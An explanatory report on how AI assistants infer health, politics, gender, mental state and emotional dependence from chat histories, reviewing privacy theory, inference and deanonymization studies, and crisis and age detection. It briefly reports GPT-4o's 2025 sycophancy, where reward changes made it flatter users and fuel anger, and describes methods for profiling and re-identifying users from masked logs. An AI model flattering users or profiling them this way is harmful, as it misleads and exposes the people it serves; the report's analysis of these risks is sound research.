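# How AI assistants infer sensitive traits, vulnerability and emotional dependence, and how those inferences can be controlled

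## What an assistant can conclude beyond what a person says

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer in ordinary language, and people ask them for help with illnesses, debts and quarrels as readily as with spreadsheets. While helping, an assistant can infer much more about a person than the person typed. Some of these inferences concern sensitive traits, meaning lasting characteristics such as health, religion, political opinion or sexual orientation whose exposure can do serious harm. Others concern how someone feels at the moment, how easily they could be hurt or swayed, or how much they have come to depend on the assistant. Many of these inferences improve the help people get, which is a large part of why the subject is difficult.

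*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of Alice, who asks an assistant for help with a short email requesting sick leave from her manager. She has not said what her job is, how she and the manager get on, or what is wrong with her. The large language model (LLM) behind the assistant can still make a plausible guess at all three, because it has learned from a vast amount of writing how offices work and how people in them address each other. If Alice asks for the day off rather than announcing it, she probably answers to somebody who can refuse. A long apology suggests that she is wary of her manager, and the request for sick leave suggests that she is ill.

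The researchers also built a tool that draws such conclusions from a user's chat history. In their example, the writer of the sick-leave note also mentions that she woke up with a fever again and can send the client handoff tonight. The tool infers that she may feel pressure to work while sick, with a confidence of 78% and a sensitivity score of 84%, and that she may have an ongoing health problem. The second inference rests mainly on the word "again". Both percentages are a language model's estimates, so the 78% does not mean that 78 in 100 such guesses turn out to be true.

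### Disclosure, memory and inference

A disclosure is something a user states about themselves in a conversation, such as Alice's remark about the fever. A memory is a fact or summary about the user that the assistant stores and uses in later conversations, as ChatGPT does with its saved memories. An inference is a conclusion that goes beyond what the user stated. Monteiro and colleagues connect the three in two steps. The system first extracts explicit facts from the messages, such as the recurring fever and the offer to send the handoff, which correspond to what current products call memories. It then derives higher-level claims from those facts, such as the ongoing illness. A user who opens a list of saved memories may therefore see the fever but not the inferred illness.

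Earlier privacy research often used "inference" more broadly, to include extracting facts a person had stated, so its accuracy figures can combine extraction with deduction. In the narrower sense, the request itself contains little information about the trait, and the assistant draws the rest from general knowledge, including how traits are distributed in a population. This lets it infer a trait from very little text, but it is also a reason to distrust the result, because a guess based on typical people will be wrong for atypical ones, as it would be if Alice were a senior surgeon who apologises to everyone.

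In a working product, the three are often mixed. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) had a language model play 300 users, each with 24 attributes taken from US Census Bureau survey data, through 80 sessions with a support assistant. When the assistant could consult its memory, 38.1% of its responses brought up something about the user from an earlier session, often as an assumption. Users sometimes confirmed it but more often let it pass. The session summary could then record it, even though its instructions asked only for what the user had said.

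Suppose that next month the assistant offers Alice a lighter schedule "given your condition". If she accepts it without comment, the assistant's guess about her health becomes part of the record. To correct it, she would have to reveal something true about her health. Kaneko and colleagues' main results come from simulated users, but in a pilot with eight people, the record also revealed more attributes of every participant when memory was on.

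### Traits, moods, vulnerability and dependence

The possible chronic illness is a lasting trait. If the person has it today, they will probably have it next year, and once an employer learns of it, the disclosure can't be undone. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation also gives health data extra protection as a special category. Traits call for the familiar safeguards of confidentiality, which are restraint in inferring them at all and strict limits on who receives the inference.

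Alice's worry about letting colleagues down is a passing emotional state that may be gone by Monday. The typical mistake is to keep a record of it, such as a note that she is an anxious employee, which turns one bad morning into a lasting description of her. Deleting the note soon afterwards prevents this, but it doesn't protect her during the morning itself, when a seller would find the information useful. Inferences about mood therefore need limits on how they are used as well as how long they are kept.

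Vulnerability is a lasting or temporary condition that makes a person easier to harm or influence, and it is easy to confuse with a sensitive trait. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI use can disempower people, includes a scheme for rating vulnerability. Its examples of no vulnerability include a user who has managed type 1 diabetes for about 15 years and one who had a bad car accident three years ago and still gets a bit anxious on highways. By the same reasoning, Alice could have a chronic illness and not be vulnerable, or have nothing worse than flu and be very vulnerable because she has no savings and nobody to call.

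*Situating Vulnerability* (2026) treats vulnerability as a property of situations rather than people. Harm depends on how the user's condition combines with the content, the course of the exchange and the design of the product, so the same user can be vulnerable in one conversation and not in the next. On this account, an assistant can recognise a dangerous situation without diagnosing the user, and its assessment applies only while that situation lasts. Such inference has an important use, because an assistant has to notice distress to respond to it. But it still requires a close reading of the conversation, which someone could also use to exploit the user. The safeguard therefore has to separate protective uses from exploitative ones, since forbidding the inference outright would prevent both.

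Emotional dependence is a strong need for contact with the assistant that persists despite distress or harm to the rest of the person's life. Alice would be an example if she talked to the assistant every night of her sick leave, stopped answering her friends and panicked when the service went down. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), which develops a questionnaire on attachment to AI, lists anxiety or withdrawal-like reactions when the AI is unavailable among the signs. It also includes a question about whether people regard the AI as an emotional companion, but someone can answer yes without being dependent in this sense. Repeated reliance on advice is even weaker evidence of dependence. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes a user who had several conversations with a chatbot called Psychologist about a girl he liked, then went back to it for further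 guidance, which may be the start of dependence or just a habit.

Keeping conversations secret does little to help a dependent user, because the company that runs the assistant already has them and may gain from the extra use. Controls have to cover how the company designs and trains the product.

### Contextual integrity

Alice wants her manager to know that she is ill, so privacy in these cases cannot simply mean secrecy. According to the theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information is acceptable when it fits the norms of the setting in which the person gave it. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each flow by five parameters: the type of information, its sender, its recipient, its subject (the person it is about) and its transmission principle (the condition under which it moves, such as confidence, consent, sale or legal compulsion).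 A description that leaves out any of the five is ambiguous.

The same email could start several information flows. Alice is the subject of all of them, and her manager is also a subject if she complains about him.

| Flow | Sender | Recipient | Information type | Condition of transmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for help | Alice | The assistant and the company running it | The request, the fever | To get an email written |
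| Reporting sick | Alice | Her manager | That she is ill and will be absent | The workplace's rules on sick leave |
| Remembering | The assistant | The assistant in later conversations | The fever, or a guess at chronic illness | The memory settings on her account |
| Selling | The company | An advertiser | The guess at chronic illness | A commercial contract |

Changing even one parameter creates a different flow of information, which needs its own justification. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to each stage in which companies report users' conversations to the police. It compares every stage with the original conversation, so that a series of small changes cannot hide how much the flow has changed overall.

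The part of the theory most directly relevant to inference is the information type. Nissenbaum describes data as a food chain in which higher-order data, such as a pregnancy, is derived from lower-order data, such as purchases of toiletries and vitamins. She argues that the norms for information about pregnancy apply however a company obtained it, and may even justify tighter limits on the purchase records. She therefore rejects the prevailing commercial view that a company entitled to the purchase records is entitled to whatever it can infer from them. By this reasoning, Alice's willingness to let an assistant process the words "fever again" does not settle whether the assistant's operator may treat her as chronically ill.

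Contextual integrity is harder to apply when the company keeps the guess to itself and uses it to choose which advertisements Alice sees, because the information reaches no new recipient. Nissenbaum reports a proposal by the computer scientist Anupam Datta to add use as a further parameter, and was increasingly persuaded by it. Cheon and colleagues instead count a change of purpose as a change in the transmission principle. Either approach would work, but some such revision is needed for assistants, because a single company can draw, store and use an inference without passing it to anyone.

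Even a legitimate message to the manager can reveal more than Alice intended if the assistant writes it. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that books a hotel for a user with diabetes and asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. The message never mentions diabetes, but the travel coordinator can guess it. To measure this, the researchers had assistants answer routine requests with sensitive records in memory, then had a separate model guess the user's condition from the reply alone. Under instructions to protect privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol named the sensitive attribute in 0.0% of cases. The other model's top three guesses still included it in 25.2% of cases, after subtracting the rate for replies written without the sensitive records. A case counted if any of five sampled replies gave the attribute away, so the risk from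 a single reply is lower.

When a new technology has no settled norms, people applying contextual integrity usually borrow them from an older setting that resembles it. But telling an assistant about a fever might resemble telling a doctor, dictating to a secretary or typing into a word processor, and these have very different norms. Diamantis argues in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025) that the freedom to choose between such comparisons would favour companies in court, because they have more money and more practice at litigation than the individuals who sue them. Cheon and colleagues also lack a settled norm to start from. They say their baseline, that a company may use conversations only to produce responses, is a moral choice and not a norm they observed among users. Nissenbaum would reply that one can skip the analogy and directly weigh interests, values and the purposes of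 the setting. That approach also leaves judges plenty of discretion. The theory is better at showing what has changed about a flow of information than at deciding who should win a dispute over it.

### How models predict, and how rewards and tests change them

A language model calculates from the preceding text what is likely to come next, as CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction* explains. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the developer adjusts many numbers called weights until the predictions improve. A mechanism called attention, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, helps the model use the parts of the text that matter most for each prediction. In an assistant, that text can include the company's instructions and stored memories as well as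 the conversation. To continue Alice's email in a fitting tone, the model must favour words that suit her position, and a mention of fever many lines earlier changes which words are likely. The model therefore needs no separate step to profile her. A system's user model is whatever it holds about a user that changes how it answers, whether as readable text or only in the model's internal activity.

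Developers then train the model further with a reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. The model writes responses to a prompt, the developer scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scores may reflect correctness, safety or whether users like the answer, and any flaws in them also shape the model's behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards for GPT-4o, among other changes. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour.

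An A/B test gives two versions of a product to different groups of users, normally assigned at random, and compares the results. OpenAI's tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The flattering GPT-4o did well in them because the people who tried it seemed to like it and the tests had no adequate measure of sycophancy. A developer that chooses versions by how much, how often or how long people use them is optimising for engagement, even if nobody there intended to keep people talking.

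### The path of an inference

Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* argues that the key question about a company is now whether people's prompts shape the system's understanding of them, and what else that understanding can serve, rather than whether the company trains on those prompts. When a model infers something about Alice from her words, the system may hold the inference for the length of one reply or for years in a profile. Someone then uses it to soften the tone of an answer, to sell her something or to keep her in the conversation. Alice, the company or a regulator can try to control the inference when it is made, stored or used, but a control at one stage does not cover the others. A ban on advertising does not remove the inference from her profile, and if she deletes the profile, the model may make the same inference from her next message about a fever.

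## Inferring health, politics, religion and personality from conversation

A remark such as Alice's "fever again" is weak evidence of a chronic illness, since plenty of healthy people catch two bugs in one winter. But a chat history contains many such remarks, and several consistent ones can support a fairly confident guess. Researchers have measured how accurate these guesses are for a range of traits and found that the errors affect some people more than others.

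### How weak cues add up

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. If 10% of an assistant's users have some trait, the prior odds that a given user has it, before anyone reads a word, are 1 to 9. Each cue then multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the cue is among people with the trait than among people without it. Suppose that 30% of people with the trait mention cancelling plans at the last minute, and 10% of everyone else does. That cue has a ratio of 3. If the same user gives two more cues, each with a ratio of 2, the odds become

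1/9 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 12/9

Odds of 12 to 9 are a probability of 12/21, or about 57%. The strongest of these cues would give only 25% by itself.

How common a trait is matters as much as the cues. For a trait that 1% of people have, the same three cues give odds of 12 to 99, or a probability of about 11%. Cues that count against a trait have ratios below 1.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the cues are independent, both among people with the trait and among people without it. If Alice mentions a fever, a cancelled dinner and a bad night's sleep, one bout of flu may explain all three, so the last two add little evidence once the fever is known. If the second and third cues always accompany the first, the correct probability stays at 25%, but multiplying would give 57%. Dependence can also strengthen the evidence. Joint pain and a facial rash are both common, but together they point to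 lupus more strongly than multiplying their separate ratios would suggest.

A language model does not work through this calculation explicitly, but its guesses can go wrong in the same ways. It may assume the wrong population or count the same fact several times. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), annotators judged whether attributes that a model had extracted from conversations made sense. The paper's possible reasons for rejecting an attribute include combining several weak clues into too strong a claim and mistaking a temporary task for a stable trait.

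### From Reddit profiles to donated chat histories

Older systems for profiling writers needed labelled training data and usually inferred only one or two attributes, such as age and gender. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed that general-purpose language models could infer such attributes without special training. The researchers gave nine models the comments from 520 public Reddit profiles and asked for eight attributes, including location, income and relationship status. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time. In one illustration, it places a commuter in Melbourne because the person complains about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated with that city. The researchers estimated that using the models cost a hundredth as much as using human labellers and took 1/240 of the time.

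The 85.5% figure is less impressive than it looks. The researchers read the profiles and used their own judgments as the correct answers, keeping only those they were at least quite certain about. They also took comments from forums likely to contain personal details. The test therefore measured whether GPT-4 could match a careful human with a search engine. It excluded people whose comments gave a human reader no clues, and it could not detect cases where the comments misled both the human and the model.

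Both gaps close when people report their own traits. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories and demographic surveys from paid volunteers and analysed data from 1,057 of them (456 in India, 206 in Nigeria, 205 in Brazil and 190 in Pakistan). They discarded ChatGPT's replies and used an open-weights model, Llama-3.3-70B, to flag every message in which users described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They removed the flagged messages, such as "I am a single mom of two", but kept others, such as "How do I pay my loan?" The same model then predicted each person's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages, so any clues it used came from messages it had not flagged.

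The researchers scored the guesses with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of people given a label who fit it, and recall is the share of people fitting the label whom the model identifies. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, so it is high only when both are high. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for each label, weighted by how many people fit it.

| Weighted F1 | Always guessing the commonest answer | Classifier trained on words and style | Llama, first 5% of history | Llama, whole history |
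|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.51 |

The first 5% of a person's message history contains most of the signal for country and gender, though the number of messages in that 5% can vary widely between users. Age took much longer, with a median of 70% of the history among people whose age bracket the model eventually settled on correctly. Even then, Llama barely beat the conventional classifier.

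The success in inferring country is the least surprising. Portuguese alone separates Brazilians from the rest of this sample, and the filter targeted self-description, so it could have left in other signs of place, such as local currency. The gender result is more informative because people hardly ever stated their gender. The researchers' classifier found personal information in 34.5% of the unfiltered messages, but only 0.27% of those disclosures concerned gender, compared with 3.0% for religion and 1.5% for political views.

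For 212 of the Indian participants, Zaman and Garimella also had Google and YouTube histories, along with answers about religion, income, education and their vote in the 2024 general election. They ran the same model on each record separately.

| Weighted F1 | ChatGPT messages | Google searches | YouTube searches | YouTube viewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Voting preference | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
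| Monthly income | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Education | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Gender | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Age bracket | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.39 |

Searches were the best source for inferring religion, because people type the names of prayers and rituals into YouTube. Conversations were better for voting, education and age, where the clues lie in longer accounts of someone's life. The gender scores are high largely because the sample had 174 men and 38 women, so guessing "man" every time would already score about 0.74. The religion scores may be inflated in a similar way, since most Indians are Hindu and a model that always guessed Hindu would probably do well. The researchers also asked about caste, but chose not to test whether models could infer it, because a working demonstration could help to legitimise automated caste profiling.

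Chat histories are thus about as revealing as the search and viewing records that advertisers have used for two decades. The two reveal somewhat different things, so a company that holds both could learn more than it could from either alone.

### What redaction leaves behind

Organisations usually remove names, places and other identifying details from conversations before sharing them. Staab and colleagues tested this safeguard by running the Reddit comments in their dataset through a commercial tool that deleted the locations, organisations, dates, ages and numbers it detected. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86% to about 55%, which is still high for text with the place names removed. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% for the attributes that human labellers had found easiest to infer, but only from 69.2% to 61.5% for the hardest.

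A redaction tool deletes the one cue with a very large likelihood ratio, such as "I live in Melbourne", but leaves dozens with small ones, which together can still reveal the trait. Even when Zaman and Garimella removed whole messages rather than single words, the remaining cues were enough to recover country and gender for most people.

The same accumulated clues can also identify the user. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), an AI agent searched masked ChatGPT logs for a rough location and affiliation, narrowed the field by job and research topic, then compared events in the chats with public career histories until one person remained. The identification was correct, but this is one confirmed case from the researchers' own group, which had at most 12 possible users, so it gives no success rate. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues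 (2026) re-identified users of the forum Hacker News and participants in Anthropic's interview project with high precision. Anyone who can link a masked history to a name can also link that name to any trait inferred from the history. Newer defences that go beyond deleting identifiers work better, and *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) reports attribute-inference accuracy below 5% for open-source models on real Reddit text.

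### Politics, personality and mental health

The main evidence on politics comes from forum posts. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 3,511 Debate.org members who had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats, and 1,992 Reddit users labelled by which of two partisan communities had welcomed their comments. GPT-4o and a smaller Llama model guessed each writer's party from one text at a time and gave each guess a confidence score from 1 to 5. A text was either one person's side of a debate or all of a user's comments in one Reddit community.

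GPT-4o scored an F1 of 0.606 from a single Reddit text on a non-political subject, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Pooling each user's texts, by taking a majority vote among the model's most confident guesses, raised the score to 0.799. On Debate.org, pooling raised it from 0.619 to 0.685. Conventional classifiers were not far behind on single texts. The best scored 0.579 on Reddit, against 0.624 for GPT-4o across all subjects. Most of the improvement came from combining many weak cues, as expected from the way odds combine.

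On Debate.org, arguments about religion (0.742) revealed political leaning nearly as well as arguments about politics (0.750), while arguments about sport, fashion and films revealed it less well. GPT-4o's confidence was also higher for texts that mentioned Tesla or Taylor Swift, which have become partisan symbols in the United States. But everyone in the study belonged to one of two groups of similar size, and the Reddit users were active partisans. Many users of AI assistants have mild or mixed views, and a forced choice between two parties would misdescribe them.

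Researchers have tried to infer personality from real conversations with an assistant. In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 ChatGPT chats from 668 people and trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to sort users into three classes for each trait. It beat random guessing in some cases but not all. In chats about relationships and personal reflection, its accuracy on extraversion was 44% above the baseline. That gain is relative, so if the baseline were one in three, the accuracy would be about 48%. In *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (2026), Desmarais reports a best accuracy of 61%, with better results from longer histories and the worst results for conscientiousness. Larger models have not clearly solved the problem. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from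 Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) tested GPT-4.1 Mini and two other models on 555 interviews about people's recent lives, and stressed the models' limitations.

The choice of data matters a great deal when measuring what models can infer about mental health. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) used simulated conversations rather than forum posts or real chats. Claude played each of 240 people profiled in a US health survey, talking to a chatbot under instructions to treat personal information as private. GPT-5.4 then read each transcript and tried to recover 21 attributes, with up to three guesses for each. It attempted about nine attributes per conversation, and its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, so it correctly recovered a third of the average profile on the first guess.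 When any of the three guesses could count, all but one of the conversations exposed at least one sensitive fact about mental health.

Part of that result is guaranteed, because the survey has only three levels of distress and three guesses must include the right one. The first guess is a fairer test, and it was right in 64.8% of cases, in a sample drawn equally from the three levels. A bigger problem is that the simulated patients revealed as many attributes as people in real counselling transcripts, but not the same ones. The severity of the patient's depression came up in 86% of simulated conversations and 27% of real ones, while the patient's sex came up in 25% of simulated conversations and 86% of real ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that their method probably overstates the exposure of mental-health details and understates the exposure of demographic ones.

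Real histories give a much fainter signal. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, had 766 people donate their chats and fill in a standard depression questionnaire. On average, the 195 with at least moderate symptoms did use ChatGPT differently. They held 14.2% of their conversations late at night, compared with 9.7% for the others, and used "I" and "me" more. But these differences were too small to pick out individuals. Given one person from each group, the best classifier would rank the more depressed one higher 59% of the time, where a coin toss would manage 50%. About 25% of the participants had such symptoms, and among those the classifier flagged the figure was 34%. In the terms used earlier, a flag had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5. (Noticing that someone is in crisis, or has become dependent on the assistant,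 is a different task, which relies on what is happening in the conversation.)

The figures tend to be lower when the tests are closer to ordinary use. Staab and colleagues and Lee and colleagues used forum posts, where people often write to express an opinion or tell a story about themselves. In the real ChatGPT histories, country and gender are easy to infer, but personality and depression are hard to infer. Method probably explains some of that gap, because the personality and depression studies of ChatGPT logs relied on small classifiers. A current frontier model that read the same conversations in full might do considerably better.

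### Who gets misread

Accuracy varied widely between groups, which the averages don't show. In Zaman and Garimella's sample, Llama correctly identified about 89% of the men but only half of the women. It labelled 165 of the 360 women as men, and only 56 of the 697 men as women. It did not correctly identify the age group of any of the 59 people aged 45 or over. It also failed to identify a quarter of the Nigerians and almost half of the Pakistanis, often taking them for Americans or Britons. Of its 124 guesses that named a country outside the study, 113 were the United States or the United Kingdom.

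The researchers read 600 of Llama's explanations for its guesses and found four recurring assumptions: technical subjects suggest a man, technical skill suggests a Westerner, fluent English suggests an American, and modern interests suggest someone young. A model's explanation doesn't always reliably describe what produced its answer, but Llama's errors closely fit these assumptions.

Stereotypes of this kind cause harm even when they are statistically sound. Two-thirds of the people in the study were men, so the prior odds that a user was a man were about 2 to 1. If questions about Linux were twice as common among men, the odds for anyone who asked one would be about 4 to 1, and a guesser trying to be right as often as possible would answer "man" every time. It would be correct for roughly 80% of the people who asked about Linux, but wrong for every woman among them.

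A longer history hardly corrected such mistakes for women. Llama recognised 46% of them from the first quarter of their messages and 50% from all of them. Random errors tend to cancel out as cues accumulate, but a cue that the model misreads the same way each time reinforces the error. If a woman asks about Linux every week, for example, the model counts each question as further evidence that she is a man. For Brazilians, accuracy fell from 94% to 81% with additional text.

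*Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) describes a man who talks to a small Google model about clothing design, and the model wrongly infers that he is a woman. The researchers tested several models and found that, for some groups, such assumptions persisted even when users stated their identity at the start of the conversation.

Newer models vary widely in how well they infer age from writing. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, showed six models three handwritten answers to the question "What is happiness?" and asked them to match the answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Lee chose these answers because they contradicted age stereotypes: the teenager had written the most formal one, and the 45-year-old had joked about hockey tickets. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time. DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time, below the one in three expected from guessing,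 yet its average confidence was 88%. When Lee asked for an age without offering the three options, even the best model came close to the teenager's age in only a third of its attempts. Three short texts are too few to show how common such errors are, but some 2026 models still made them with high confidence.

In the political study, GPT-4o's confidence was a good guide, with F1 rising from around 0.5 for its least confident guesses to above 0.8 for its most confident. But in Lee's test, confidence was unrelated or inversely related to accuracy for five of the six models. Anyone who wants to use or display a model's confidence therefore has to check first whether it tracks accuracy, for that model and on the kind of people it will be applied to.

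### Whether accuracy or error is the greater danger

Zaman and Garimella describe how inference can take privacy from people who fit a model's assumptions and assign the wrong traits to people who don't. Which harm is worse depends partly on how accurate the inference is. About two-thirds of the people whom Sehgal and colleagues' classifier flagged fell below the threshold for moderate depression, so a company that acted on those flags would mostly be treating the wrong people as depressed. Error is the greater danger when an inference is that weak. Exposure matters more where the guesses are mostly right, as with the party loyalties of active partisans, because people can't take back true information or dispute it.

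The two harms also overlap. An employer who refuses to hire gay people would also reject a straight applicant whom a model has wrongly labelled as gay, because the employer acts on a belief about the applicant. In the example of the three cues, 43 of every 100 people flagged would lack the trait but would be treated the same way as the 57 who have it.

An inference with a high error rate can still be exploited. A doctor would not diagnose anyone on a likelihood ratio of 1.5, but an advertiser or a political campaign might find it useful, because a message sent to the wrong person costs them very little. Desmarais reports that the personality study's researchers judged the risk to any one person to be quite small but saw major risks at scale, such as manipulation campaigns.

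Today, error is probably the larger problem for inferences about depression and personality, and for people whom models persistently misread. In the longer run, accuracy is the more serious danger, because better models will correctly infer the sensitive traits of more people. To stop mistaking a Nigerian woman who writes software for an American man, a model would have to infer her gender and country from messages in which she mentioned neither. Protecting her from both misidentification and exposure therefore requires limits on which traits a company may infer and what it may do with them.

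## Detecting distress, vulnerability and emotional dependence

Sehgal and colleagues trained a classifier that could barely distinguish depressed people from others, even when it had a person's whole ChatGPT history. A crisis can be much easier to recognise, because a person may write outright that they want to die, and the assistant then only has to take the message seriously. Most of what companies try to detect falls between these two in difficulty, such as distress that a person only hints at, or dependence on the assistant that grows over weeks.

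### From signals to a flag

Suppose that Alice, still at home on sick leave, tells her assistant at two in the morning that nobody else listens to her, and this is her sixth conversation of the day. Her wording, the hour and the frequency are all signals. But a night-shift nurse also writes at that hour, so it is more informative to compare Alice's current habits with her habits a month earlier. If she speaks instead of typing, her pitch, pace and pauses may also be signs of distress.

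Developers can flag signs of distress or dependence in a conversation by giving it to a language model with a written question about it. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) built 25 classifiers this way, each of which answers yes, no or unsure. Five broad classifiers check a whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem problems and possible dependence. If one gives a positive result, narrower classifiers linked to it look for specific cues, such as a user seeking support or an assistant calling the user "honey". Running the broad classifiers first saves a great deal of computing, but the narrower ones never check conversations that the broad ones miss.

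A classifier flags a conversation if it detects its cue in even one message, so longer conversations are more likely to be flagged wrongly. For each user, the researchers calculated the share of conversations that each classifier flagged. They then fitted a straight line to the daily shares and used its slope to see whether the cues were becoming more or less common. They treat the results as descriptive statistics and do not expect them to be highly precise for any one conversation.

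The classifiers analysed transcripts of spoken chats, so tone of voice did not affect these flags. Software can estimate emotion from sound, and in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used it to confirm that one chatbot voice sounded happier than another. Neither study tested whether software can detect distress in a user's voice, which is a harder problem.

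### Crisis detection and age estimation in ChatGPT

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to recognise warning signs as it writes its replies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the company's detailed guides, called taxonomies, to the signs of psychosis, suicidal thinking and unhealthy attachment, and to how the model should respond. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal replies, rating the model's replies or giving advice. ChatGPT can also switch a sensitive conversation to a safer model.

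A single conversation may not contain enough information to show that someone is at risk. Someone who talks about hurting themselves on Monday may open a new chat on Thursday and ask a question that looks harmless by itself. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short notes about earlier warning signs, written by a model trained for the purpose. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, uses them only when a serious safety concern arises and does not intend them for personalisation. In its tests of difficult cases spread over several conversations, safe responses increased by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others, but OpenAI does not give the starting rates. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some of these sensitive notes contain mistakes.

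Age estimation depends more on habits. At its launch in January 2026, OpenAI's system used the age of the account, the user's active hours, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). By late November, the signals listed in OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* included general topics of conversation. If the system predicts that someone may be under 18, it can move them into ChatGPT for Teens even if they gave an adult's date of birth. That version restricts content such as romantic or violent roleplay and has no advertisements. OpenAI also applies the safer settings when it is unsure of someone's age.

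An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager can correct the error by giving a live selfie or government ID to Persona, an outside company. Persona deletes the image within seven days, and OpenAI never receives it. Verification also stops further age prediction on the account. Users who don't want OpenAI to predict their age must either verify it this way or object by email.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, found serious gaps in both kinds of detection. Testers from outside the company tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the teen version launched. After launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals the testers thought it should have made. Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version over many days, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged the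 claim.

Parents who link their account to their child's are supposed to receive an alert in some high-risk situations. The testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new linked accounts, and no alert arrived. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes a case from the same tests in which a tester posing as a 13-year-old talked for 15 minutes about harming herself. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. Some of these failures may have occurred because new test accounts have less history than most teenagers' accounts, but real teenagers also open new accounts.

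### Measuring emotional dependence

Emotional dependence, unlike age, has no clear definition. Fang and colleagues measured it with the ADS-9, a version of the Affective Dependence Scale, which covers distress at being separated from the chatbot and the feeling of needing it. Participants rate statements from 1 to 5, and the ratings are averaged. A separate scale of problematic use covers compulsive use and the harm it does to the rest of a person's life. This report defines emotional dependence as a strong need that persists despite distress or harm, which draws on both scales.

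Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI recruited 2,539 people for a 28-day randomised trial, and 981 completed it. They asked everyone to talk to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. Each participant used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and received a daily personal topic, a daily non-personal topic or a free choice of subject. These combinations made nine groups of about 109 people each.

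The table shows how each factor related to final scores, after adjusting for the participant's earlier score, age and gender. The first three rows are also adjusted for daily time with the chatbot. A dash marks a result that Fang and colleagues did not report as statistically significant.

| Regression coefficient | Loneliness (scale 1–4) | Socialising (0–5) | Emotional dependence (1–5) | Problematic use (1–5) |
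|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, compared with text | −0.04 | – | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice, compared with text | −0.03 | – | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics, compared with free choice | +0.03 | – | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The differences between arms are small. The largest is about 0.1 points of emotional dependence, compared with a standard deviation of 0.73 in participants' scores after the first week. Most people scored low throughout. The average after the first week was 1.45, close to the bottom of the scale.

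The comparisons between randomly assigned arms are the strongest evidence in the study, but adjusting for usage time weakens them. People used the engaging voice for an average of 6.16 minutes a day and text for 4.35 minutes, so the assigned version affected usage time. If a warmer voice keeps people talking, and talking longer makes them more dependent, the adjusted figures leave out that part of the voice's effect.

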